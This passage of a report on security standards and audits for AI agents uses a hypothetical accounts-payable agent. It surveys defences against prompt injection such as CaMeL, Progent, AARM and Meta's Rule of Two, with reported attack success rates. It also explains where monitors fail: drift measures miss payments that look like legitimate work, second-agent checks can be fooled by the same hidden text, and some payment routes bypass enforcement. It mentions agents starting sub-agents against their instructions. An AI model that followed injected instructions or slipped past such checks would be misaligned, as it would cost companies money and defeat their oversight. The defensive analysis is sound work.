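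The policies prevent agents from completing many ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and hides attackers' instructions in the material they read. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks with each of two models. Turning the policies off roughly doubled the number of completed tasks but let a few attacks through.

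Planning in advance can still leave agents vulnerable when they delegate to each other. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without any policies on a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent delegates to sub-agents, and found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. If the main agent tells a sub-agent to "pay this invoice" and pastes in the email, the sub-agent's privileged model reads the hidden sentence as part of its instructions. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends pasted text through a separate channel that the privileged model can't see.

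Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, leaving out tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
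| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If an invoice mentions a credit note in another folder, an ordinary agent can look for it, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already allowed for credit notes.

None of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so in this test multi-CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by about 20 percentage points without preventing any successful attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapted to a model's defences had some success against every leading model in a large public competition.

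CaMeLoT, a successor to CaMeL, checks the privileged model's program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, the model receives a description of the faulty path and tries again. One rule from Nikolaou and colleagues is that the payment tool never receives a recipient or an amount from an untrusted source. That rule would block all the accounts-payable agent's payments, because the amounts come from emails. The company could apply the rule to recipients only and rely on its payment gateway to limit the amounts.

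Garby and colleagues also built their own agent and proved mathematically that its interpreter tracks untrusted data correctly. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't prevent this, since the user wanted the agent to act on the file.

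Tracking also doesn't help when an approved supplier bills for goods that never arrived. The company needs another check, such as comparing the invoice with a delivery record.

### Forbidding a combination of capabilities

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much simpler to apply. It allows an agent at most two of the following in a single session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

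- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three is not allowed to act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the company has to validate them in some other reliable way.

The accounts-payable agent reads emails from strangers, uses the company's financial records and sends money, so it has all three. The company could have an employee approve each payment. It could instead let the agent read emails only from trusted senders, although a thief who breaks into a supplier's mailbox would then count as trusted.

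An auditor can check most of this from a list of the agent's inputs and tools, without studying an interpreter. But it isn't always clear whether an agent has a capability. Meta, for example, considers an email assistant's external communication restricted enough if it may write only to trusted recipients. By the same reasoning, an agent that can pay only into accounts on file might satisfy the rule without human approval, even though it moves money. A standard would have to specify how tight such a restriction must be.

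It would also have to cover agents that work together. A company could have one agent read the emails and another make the payments, and claim that neither has all three capabilities. If the first agent passes the suppliers' text to the second, the second is processing untrustworthy input too.

Meta says developers should not treat the rule as "a finish line". The rule supplements the principle of giving an agent as little access as possible, and it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. In a standard, it would therefore be a minimum requirement. CaMeL, by contrast, is an attempt to let an agent have all three capabilities safely.

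### Limiting the harm if the model fails

A company can also assume that the model will at some point do the worst thing its tools allow. The corresponding property is that the harm stays below a stated level, whatever the model does, until someone independent makes a decision. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, defines three measures that help make this precise. The last column applies them to the accounts-payable agent, assuming that its gateway pays only into accounts on file.

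| Measure | Meaning | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach | The mailbox, the supplier file, its sub-agents and the approved suppliers' bank accounts |
| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible once its safeguards are in force | Up to $500 a day in wrong payments to approved suppliers, and bills that it fails to pay |
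| Maximum completed effect | The most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required | $500 for each day until a person has to make a decision |

The maximum completed effect is easy to underestimate because the $500 limit resets automatically every midnight. If the grant runs from 1 October through 31 December, the agent can pay out 92 × $500 = $46,000 before it needs a new one. If the gateway instead stops every Sunday at midnight and restarts only after a manager has reviewed the week's payments, the maximum is 7 × $500 = $3,500. A weekly review that the manager could skip would leave the maximum at $46,000.

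The reachable surface can also be larger than it looks. If the company uses a model hosted by an outside provider, the harness sends the suppliers' emails to that provider.

A limit on payments does not cover every kind of loss either. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract. If the contract runs for three years at $40 a month, the first payment is only $40, but the company has committed itself to 36 × $40 = $1,440. To keep the harm within its limit, the company would also have to require approval for new commitments.

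These limits are easy to enforce, because a gateway can count dollars and days. They also inconvenience the company somewhat, because an employee rather than the agent has to pay any invoice above $500, and a manager on holiday needs a deputy to do the weekly review.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A standard could require that no agent in the chain start a protected action more than 60 seconds after an authorised person orders a stop. It could also require that certain actions remain reversible for a stated time.

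OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. If an employee shuts down the accounts-payable agent, a sub-agent on another server may still have a valid token and continue to pay invoices. If the employee cancels the tokens instead, a payment that has already reached the bank will still go through. So a company needs to be able to do both. The gateway makes this easier because one switch there can block every agent's payments.

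Bank transfers are often hard to reverse, but the gateway could hold each payment for 24 hours before sending it. An employee who notices a suspicious payment within that time can cancel it before the company loses any money. The delay would make some payments late, so the company might hold only payments above $100 or those to recently added suppliers.

Such a delay cannot undo a disclosure once an outsider has read the information, so a standard would have to prevent disclosures, for instance by requiring approval before an agent sends confidential data outside the company.

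Stopping an agent abruptly can cause damage. Suppose the agent has paid invoice 1042 but not yet marked it as paid when an employee shuts it down. After a restart, the agent may pay the invoice again. The gateway can prevent this by refusing a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number. Companies are more likely to discover such problems if they run response drills, which OpenAI recommends doing before giving agents broad autonomy.

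### Keeping a record that the agent can't alter

After an incident, the company needs to know what the agent did and who authorised it. A standard could require a log, which the agent cannot change or delete, of every protected action and every attempt that the gateway refused. OpenAI says a company should collect, at a minimum, who started the task, which agent carried it out, the relevant context and policy, the tool and destination, any approvals or refusals, and the result.

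To make the record complete, the gateway can write an entry before it sends each payment and refuse the payment if it can't write the entry. A fault in the logging system would then stop all payments. The company also has to check for payments that bypassed the gateway, which it can do by comparing the record with the bank's statements.

To stop the agent from altering the record, the company can keep it on a system to which the agent has no access. An administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password, might still be able to change it. A common remedy is to link the entries with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code. Finding a different text with the same code is practically impossible. Each entry's code depends on the one before it:

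hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If the company sends the latest code to its auditor every evening, nobody can later change an earlier entry without producing a mismatch. This makes the record tamper-evident, which is a stronger property than append-only. Software with an append-only log never edits existing entries, but someone with access to the underlying file may still be able to change them.

A detailed record poses a privacy risk because suppliers' emails may contain personal information. OpenAI therefore advises companies to keep the references and decisions a reviewer needs without collecting content indiscriminately.

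### Checking every action against rules

A company with many kinds of agent can't build a separate gateway for each one, but it can use a general enforcement point that checks each tool call against written rules. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes one for which a language model writes the rules. If a manager asks the accounts-payable agent to pay the paper supplier's invoices, the model might write rules that let the agent search the mailbox for that supplier's emails and pay that supplier. The enforcement point would then block every other tool call.

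The model updates the rules as the agent learns more, which gives an attacker an opening. A hidden instruction might persuade it to allow payments to a thief. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can work out whether one set of rules allows anything that the other doesn't. If A(P) is the set of actions that policy P allows, an update to P′ takes effect automatically only if

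A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, much as they do under attenuation.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with agents based on GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. But in these tests the software automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore show how well the model wrote the rules and how well the software applied them, but they don't test the guarantee about shrinking permissions, which depends on someone refusing bad updates. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this person would not have had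 much to approve.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules and don't address attacks on an agent's text output. Progent's rules also apply to only one call at a time. A rule could cap each payment at $500, but the company would still need a gateway to add up the day's payments.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules which only allow or forbid actions are not expressive enough. Deontic logic covers permissions and prohibitions, as well as obligations and exemptions from them. With the paper's system, AgenticRei, the company could write that the agent may pay a new supplier but must then notify the finance manager within an hour, unless the manager added the supplier that day. The company could also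 state which rule takes priority when two conflict.

AgenticRei refuses an action if no rule permits it or if the system fails. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Joshi and colleagues support their argument mainly with examples, and their prototype only simulates credential checks. Its log is append-only but not tamper-evident.

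The obligations are harder to enforce than the permissions. AgenticRei tells the agent to send the notice, starts a timer, and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. It can detect the failure but can't make the model comply. A company that needs the notice sent every time would do better to have ordinary software send it.

### What software can guarantee and what testers can only measure

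A standard could require that an agent pay only into accounts on file, and a gateway can enforce that rule. Ignoring instructions hidden in emails is a tendency of the model, which nobody can prove by inspecting it. A tester has to try many attacks and count how many succeed, and the result may change when the company updates the model or attackers find new methods.

Writing a rule into a model's instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Joshi and colleagues note that the designers of A2AS, a security framework that relies on such instructions, acknowledge that a model may misinterpret them or follow them only in part. OpenAI similarly distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews the first one's actions. It says companies should never rely on advisory checks alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

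Most real requirements contain some of each:

| Property | What software can enforce | What still depends on the model or on people |
|---|---|---|
| Emails don't determine which account receives money | Payments go only to accounts on file | Whether employees enter the right accounts |
| Harm is limited | Payments stop at $500 a day and at the end of each week | Whether the manager's review catches wrong payments |
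| People can stop the agent | The gateway blocks payments after a stop order | Whether anyone notices the problem in time |
| The record is complete | The gateway makes no payment without an entry | Whether the model's stated reason for a payment is accurate |

Human approval belongs in the last column, although it takes place outside the model. Meta mentions users who confirm warnings without reading them. A standard could require approval before an agent acts, and software can enforce that requirement, but a company can only measure how often the approver catches a bad action.

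A standard can still usefully include a tendency. If one attack in a thousand succeeds against a better model, compared with one in ten against the old one, the company will have far fewer incidents. But the standard should express the tendency as a rate measured by a stated test, and should not let a vendor offer that rate as proof that something never happens.

### Does strict enforcement defeat the purpose of an agent?

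People use agents because they can deal with situations nobody planned for. If an agent may do only what someone has already approved, the company might as well use conventional software. Results for CaMeL and other systems give this objection some support. Garby and colleagues cite a test on AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks in which a system called TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. OpenAI adds that controls that make legitimate work difficult can drive employees to tools with fewer safeguards.

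The loss in completed tasks may shrink as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. On the multi-agent tests, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by about 54 percentage points for GPT-4.1, 21 for GPT-5.5 and 7 for Claude Fable 5, leaving out the tasks that Fable 5 refused. Better models seem to write programs that anticipate more of what can happen. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, however, the drop was 8 points for GPT-5.5 and about 20 for Fable 5. These tests also ran without policies, so they don't show whether better models reduce the larger loss that policies cause.

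Another reply is to allow exceptions. The agent that Garby and colleagues built can mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use, and it completed noticeably fewer tasks without this ability. Both of its failures involved such an exception. Exceptions that need human approval are safer as long as they are rare. If an employee has to approve every payment, the agent saves little work and consent fatigue becomes likely.

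Some of the lost tasks are also ones that a careful company would not want an agent to complete. For example, an agent fails a benchmark task if it refuses to read a file and make whatever payment the file specifies, but a finance manager might want it to refuse.

A company can strictly control a few actions and leave the rest unrestricted. The accounts-payable agent needs flexibility to read badly formatted invoices, match them with orders and work out which of two similar suppliers sent them, but not to decide which bank account belongs to a supplier. A gateway can control only the payment, without restricting how the agent does the rest of its work.

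This works less well for an agent whose consequential actions depend on what it reads. A research assistant has to choose its next web page based on the last one, and a coding agent may need to install software that it learned about from a document. Requiring either agent to plan every step in advance would make it much less useful. A standard that applies to all agents should therefore not require a design like CaMeL's. It could instead require each company to list its protected actions and show what enforces the limits on them. The standard would also need to name some actions that every list must include, such as moving money, because otherwise a company could comply by listing very little.

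## What do the frameworks for AI agents require?

Almost every security framework for AI agents limits an agent's authority. The most common limit allows an agent only the access it needs. AIUC-1, a commercial standard, requires an agent's actions to fit its purpose, and AARM, a specification for security products, requires a check before each action. None of these wordings clearly forbids three sub-agents from each paying $200 on the same day when the company's daily limit is $500.

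### Only the access an agent needs

NIST plans to adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI through a series of overlays. It renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to COSIS on 20 October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Two of the project's five proposed use cases cover agents, one for a single agent and one for several agents working together. However, the only overlay text on the project's page in October was a January outline for predictive AI.

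That outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), puts the two agent overlays in the last of five volumes, after those on method, predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. NIST intended to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027. A company that deploys an agent before then has the general catalogue but no finished version for agents.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that NIST derives each overlay by tailoring a baseline, so the catalogue still gives a good idea of what the overlays will contain. The closest existing control is AC-6, on least privilege, which requires an organisation to give users, or processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An agent can fairly be described as a process acting for a user. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines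 but not the low one.

To check AC-6 for the accounts-payable agent, an assessor would follow SP 800-53A:

- Examine the list of the agent's permissions and the settings that enforce them.
- Interview the manager who decided which permissions the agent needs.
- Test the limits, perhaps by having the agent try to edit the supplier file.

If the agent can't edit the file, the company has good evidence that this part of the control works. But the assessor still doesn't know how much the agent can spend. Each sub-agent needs permission to make payments, so all three would pass, and together they could still pay out $600.

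AC-6 states a property, but a vague one, because the company decides what the agent needs. A manager might think the agent has to read the whole mailbox while the assessor thinks one folder would do, and AC-6 gives no way to decide between them. A NIST overlay could be more exact, for example by adding guidance that any limit on an amount applies to an agent and its sub-agents together. NIST may not add this, because the project focuses on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, and the company's records could have kept all three in the $600 example.

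In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies, from Australia, the United States (two agencies), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published joint guidance that goes further. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) starts from the same principle, that an agent should have the minimum privileges for its task, and then describes what can go wrong when a company applies the principle only once.

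In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because these actions are taken under the agent's identity. The agencies recommend checking identity and authority again at every request, through one central decision point.

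In their most exact passage on delegation, the agencies tell developers to prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The timers and recorded chains correspond to the expiry and tracing clauses of bounded delegation, and an auditor could check both from the grants. But read literally, the sentence permits an agent to delegate without approval as long as the delegation has a timer and a record. The agencies presumably want approval as well. They also don't specify that a sub-agent's authority must end no later than its parent's, so a sub-agent with a timer could still outlast the agent that started it.

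Another pair of recommendations combines a required property with a way to check it. The agencies tell organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and to deny access to any agent that isn't in it. They also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. If the registry lists the accounts-payable agent and three sub-agents, and an auditor finds five agents with access to the payment system, at least one of them violates the rule.

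Most of the guidance is less definite. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners offer no certificate and don't specify what evidence would show that an organisation has followed their advice. They recommend detailed logs, attack exercises and regular reviews by third parties. They also admit that methods for evaluating agents are immature, and that the gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". For now, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which, taken literally, might rule out giving an agent any access to a company's bank account.

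Two other bodies have extended older lists of controls. In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It builds on the alliance's matrix for cloud services, which already included least privilege. In April 2026, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) published a companion guide that explains how to apply the CIS Controls, a general list of safeguards, to agents.

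These extensions are convenient for companies that already report against the older lists, but the evidence they require varies. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, for example, a company can answer a questionnaire about its own controls and publish the answers. A buyer would learn that the company claims to apply least privilege, but would have to ask more questions to find out what its agents can do.

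### Only actions that fit the agent's purpose

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, created AIUC-1, a standard against which companies can have their agents certified. The start-up had raised $15 million when it launched in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Co-founder Rune Kvist compared the idea to car crash tests, which independent bodies run instead of carmakers. Insurers played a part in the history of crash tests and in the origins of UL, the laboratory that tests electrical appliances.

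AIUC-1's requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and societal risks. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, according to *AIUC-1*, Zeno.FM's description of a podcast with AIUC and Schellman, one of its auditors.

One requirement deals directly with an agent's authority. An organisation must have safeguards that restrict an agent's access and actions to those "consistent with operational context and declared objectives", as worded in the catalogue of frameworks from LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. The aim is a property, since an action either fits the declared objectives or doesn't, but the safeguards the organisation must implement are controls.

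How much this requirement protects the company depends on how specifically the agent's objectives are declared. Making $600 in payments in a day is plainly inconsistent with the objective "pay approved suppliers, up to $500 a day in total", but probably complies with "handle accounts payable". A vendor therefore has some reason to declare its agent's objectives broadly, and a buyer needs to read the declaration as well as the certificate.

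According to Zeno.FM, auditors rely on three kinds of evidence: policies, technical controls that they check by reviewing code, and adversarial tests. For the accounts-payable agent, they could read the company's payment policy, then look for the gateway code that adds up the day's payments. Testers would send the agent simulated attacks, which run into the thousands in a full assessment. BSI audits the organisation's governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Outside testers must repeat some of the technical tests at least every three months, which suits agents better than a yearly audit because a company may change the model several times a year.

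This is stronger evidence than a policy and a screenshot, but attacks alone could miss the $600, because the sub-agents can overspend without anyone attacking the agent. A tester would have to send the agent thirty ordinary invoices on the same morning and add up the payments. AIUC is aware that agents can cause problems together. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC said the board's report was right to cover subjects including multi-agent interactions and financial-transaction controls.

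The insurance is the most unusual part of the scheme. AIUC writes the standard, has an interest in selling certificates, and arranges insurance through Lloyd's of London for agents that meet it. It may therefore certify agents too easily, as credit-rating agencies gave generous ratings before 2008 to the companies that paid them. AIUC answers that it loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. In the inequality for lenient audits, qV + c > pL, insurance raises L, the loss from being careless.

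The strength of this incentive depends on details that a buyer of the agent rarely sees. If insurers at Lloyd's bear most of a loss, AIUC may lose little. The policy may also exclude some kinds of harm, and the insurance gives nobody a reason to test harder for those. Even so, AIUC has more to lose from a bad certificate than an ordinary auditor, whose client may never notice the mistake.

### A check before every action

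AARM is a specification for products that sit between an agent and its tools. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, starts from the assumption that an attacker may already control the agent, so the decision about each action has to come from an enforcement point outside it. The product examines the agent's request and makes one of five decisions:

- Allow: the agent pays $120 to an approved supplier.
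- Deny: a payment to an unknown account doesn't go through.
- Modify: the product replaces an account number with the one on file.
- Step up: a $400 payment waits for a manager's approval.
- Defer: the supplier file is temporarily unavailable, so the payment waits until the product can check it.

Errico specifies the last decision in some detail. While the payment for an invoice is waiting, the agent can't mark that invoice as paid, because that step depends on the payment, but it should be able to continue with other invoices. If nobody resolves the uncertainty in time, the product must deny the payment by default. A buyer would also want to test whether the product checks the spending limit again before releasing a waiting payment. If the agent pays $400 while a $300 payment is waiting, and the product then releases the $300 without checking the new total, the company will have paid $700.

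Of the nine requirements, a product must meet the first six to count as AARM-compliant, and the other three are recommendations. Under one recommendation, least privilege, a product would issue temporary credentials that cover only the action at hand. Errico's test is to submit a request to read data, then verify that the resulting credential can't write any. The property is precise and the check is repeatable, yet a compliant product may leave out least privilege and let the agent use a login with full access to the bank account. Errico warns that even perfect checks fail "if the agent's execution identity is too powerful".

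The first requirement matters most for bounded delegation, because no limit works if the agent can get around the check. AARM's *Conformance Requirements* states it as a property: "No action may bypass the control plane." The reference monitor of 1972 had to meet the same condition. But the test in Errico's paper is much narrower. The tester sets a rule that forbids an action, submits that action, and confirms that the product blocks it and records the refusal.

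This test shows that the product can stop a request it detects, but not that it detects every request. An AARM product can insert its checks into the agent's own code, but Errico warns that such a product will miss tools that the company adds later or reaches through code without the checks. The product can still be compliant, even though it would have no record of a payment that the agent made through the bank's website.

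Sub-agents cause a similar problem. A compliant product has to record what an agent has done within a session and use this in its decisions. If each of the three sub-agents has its own session, the product may count three separate totals of $200. A company could configure a rule that adds up these totals, but a product could pass the session test without supporting such a rule. Errico describes coherent authorisation across several agents as unsolved.

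A further recommendation is to measure how far an agent has drifted from its user's request. The product converts the original request r₀ and the current action aₙ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cos(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a distance near zero means the action closely resembles the request. If a manager asks the agent to pay today's invoices and it starts exporting employees' records instead, the distance should be large. But the distance may well be small if a hidden sentence makes the agent pay $480 to a thief, because the agent is still paying an invoice.

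This measure can work only when the attacker wants something that looks unlike the request. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, written by a leader of the AARM group, therefore overstates its reach in claiming that it flags departures from the request "regardless of how the deviation was induced". Errico is more careful and leaves open whether some attacks will be indistinguishable from legitimate work.

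Errico also wants products to track drift over a series of actions, and suggests using a running maximum or a moving average of the distances. Neither can be higher than the largest single distance, so both would miss a series in which every action looks close to the request, such as reading two suppliers' invoices and then telling one supplier the other's prices.

The two versions of AARM also differ on what an action should match. Errico's version refers to the user's original request, but the shorter version on the AARM website refers to the "stated agent intent". If the agent supplies that statement, an attacker who controls the agent can change it, so an auditor would need to find out where the product gets it.

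To claim conformance, a vendor tests its own product, runs it with real workloads, and submits a package of evidence. It receives a report within 14 days. According to AARM, the working group that reviews the evidence also writes the tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, which now hosts the group, welcomes technology providers as members, so other vendors may help judge the evidence.

The AI company Airia (2026) announced in August that its gateway had achieved conformance and called its enforcement "independently verified". Such a review is better than none, but like an Orange Book rating, it covers the product and not any customer's installation of it.

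AARM also has close ties to commercial interests. Vanta, which sells compliance software, donated the specification to a foundation of the Cloud Security Alliance in April 2026. According to the alliance, Vanta is a corporate member and Errico still leads the work. Vanta cites 42 security companies in AARM's registry as evidence that agents need stronger security at the point of action, but companies that sell such products are likely to hold that view.

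### Lists of risks and plans for managing them

Some frameworks set no limit on an agent's authority. The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which describes the most serious risks, including the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. The list helps a company decide which risks to focus on, but an auditor can't pass or fail an agent against it, and a company that claims to "cover the OWASP Top 10" could mean almost anything by that.

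OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is more useful for an audit. Its requirements are statements for a tester to verify, sorted into three levels so that a company can match the depth of checking to its risks. A requirement written this way can be a control or a property.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to AI and requires a company to assess how its AI systems affect people. An annex lists controls, such as ensuring that people use each system as intended. As with ISO 27001, a company could accept the risk that its agent overspends and still keep its certificate.

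In early 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for agentic AI, which adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. In March, a critique from Stanford objected that the profile's controls assume the condition they are supposed to secure.

This objection is worth applying to any framework for agents. A control is circular in this way if it works only while the agent behaves well. For example, a company could instruct the accounts-payable agent to report every sub-agent it starts, but an agent that starts sub-agents against its instructions may not report them. The registry that the six agencies recommend avoids this problem because the payment system refuses any agent that isn't registered, even if no one has reported it. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check the first one's tasks, but this is more doubtful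 because the same hidden sentence could deceive both.

### Which frameworks name properties?

The table compares what each framework requires on a single subject, the limits on an agent's authority.

| Framework | What it requires | Kind of requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's overlays (COSIS) | No agent overlay yet; control AC-6 allows only the access that tasks need | Property, but vague | Documents, interviews and tests |
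| Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Minimum privileges; delegation with an expiry and a recorded chain of grants | Properties and controls | None specified; recommends logs and outside reviews |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards that keep actions "consistent with operational context and declared objectives" | Control with a property as its aim | Policies, code review and adversarial tests |
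| AARM, required part | No action avoids the check, and the product blocks whatever the customer's policy denies | Property | The vendor's test results, which a working group reviews |
| AARM, recommended part | Credentials cover only the action at hand | Property | A test that a credential for reading can't write |
| OWASP Top 10 | Nothing; names abuse of privileges as a risk | List of risks | None |
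| OWASP verification standard | Statements for a tester to verify | Controls and properties | The tester's results |
| Cloud Security Alliance's matrix | Least privilege, among 243 objectives | Mostly controls | Questionnaire or audit |
| CIS companion guide | CIS safeguards, applied to agents | Controls | Usually the company's own assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process for managing AI risks, including use as intended | Process | Audit of documents and records |
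| Berkeley profile | Practices for managing the risks of agents | Process and controls | None specified |

These frameworks specify properties more often than their reputation as checklists suggests, but those that do usually leave the company to define the most important part. AC-6 depends on which access the company considers necessary, AIUC-1 on the objectives it declares, and AARM on the policy it writes. This is partly unavoidable, because no standards body can know that a particular company's limit should be $500. But it means two companies can meet the same requirement even if one has promised its customers almost nothing.

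A standard could require every company to state a maximum for each kind of protected action, and to count an agent and all its sub-agents towards the same maximum. Each company could still choose the amount. Neither the nine requirements of AARM nor the six agencies' recommendations include such a rule. The agencies do suggest limiting an agent's use of resources, but mainly to interrupt long-running tasks.

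Strict requirements don't always come with strong evidence either. AARM has the strictest requirement in the table, that no action may avoid the check, but supports it with a test of only one blocked action. The agencies' rule about registered agents is more modest, but an auditor can check exactly what it requires by comparing the registry with the running agents. A buyer who compares only the frameworks' wording would probably prefer AARM on this point and could end up with weaker assurance.

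The frameworks can also fill one another's gaps. The company could write "the agent and its sub-agents never pay out more than $500 in a day" as its declared objective for AIUC-1, and enter the same sentence as a rule in an AARM product. The auditors could then test that exact statement, and the product could enforce it. Someone would still have to check that the agent has no way to pay that bypasses the product.

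## How could an auditor check a property of an agent?

The company requires that its accounts-payable agent and all its sub-agents together never pay out more than $500 in a day. The auditor has to judge whether this will be true on future days, without knowing which emails will arrive.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A design argument, like the safety case for the payment gateway, explains why the limit holds whatever the model does. It is the only kind of evidence that covers emails nobody has written yet. But it describes the design, and the system the company is running may be different.

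The auditor therefore also inspects the running configuration by reading the limit from the live gateway instead of a screenshot, checking that the running code matches the code they reviewed, and asking the bank who can move money out of the account. But an inspection covers only the day it takes place.

An auditor can find mistakes in the argument by trying to break the limit. A single day with $600 of payments would refute the claim. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the target. A gateway that refuses a payment will normally refuse the same request again in the same circumstances, but a model may react differently to the same email the second time.

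Logs show whether the limit held in the past, if they are complete and the agent can't alter them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that a record can be genuine but incomplete. They cite a checking tool that stopped reading any web page after 8,388,608 bytes. Its record of a longer page could be correct, signed and unaltered but cover only the beginning. Similarly, the gateway's log leaves out any payment that bypassed the gateway.

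Finally, software can keep checking between audits. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks an agent's handling of personal data against a written privacy policy as the data moves. Several language models first translate the policy into rules, and a vote settles any differences between their translations, though the result could still be wrong. The accounts-payable agent needs only a short program that compares the bank's total with the gateway's every night and alerts the auditor to any difference.

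### What do 300 failed attacks prove?

The auditor may also want to know how often a hidden instruction in an email makes the model request a payment to a thief. The gateway should refuse the payment, but a model that rarely makes such requests gives the company a second layer of protection.

Suppose each hostile email succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n emails fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with n failures, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

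(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 300 attacks with no successes, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, or 10 successes per 1,000 hostile messages on average. To claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 3,000 attacks with no successes.

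The calculation also requires the test attacks to be a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, but thieves change wordings that fail and reuse ones that work. The test emails may also not be independent of each other. Suppose a tester writes 300 emails by making small changes to 10 templates, and all the emails from a template succeed or fail together. The tester has then run only 10 independent trials, so the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

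The auditor also can't work out from a single-attempt rate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The actual rates are lower probably because some attacks work fairly easily while others almost never work, even when repeated many times.

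### How well do models resist attackers who adapt?

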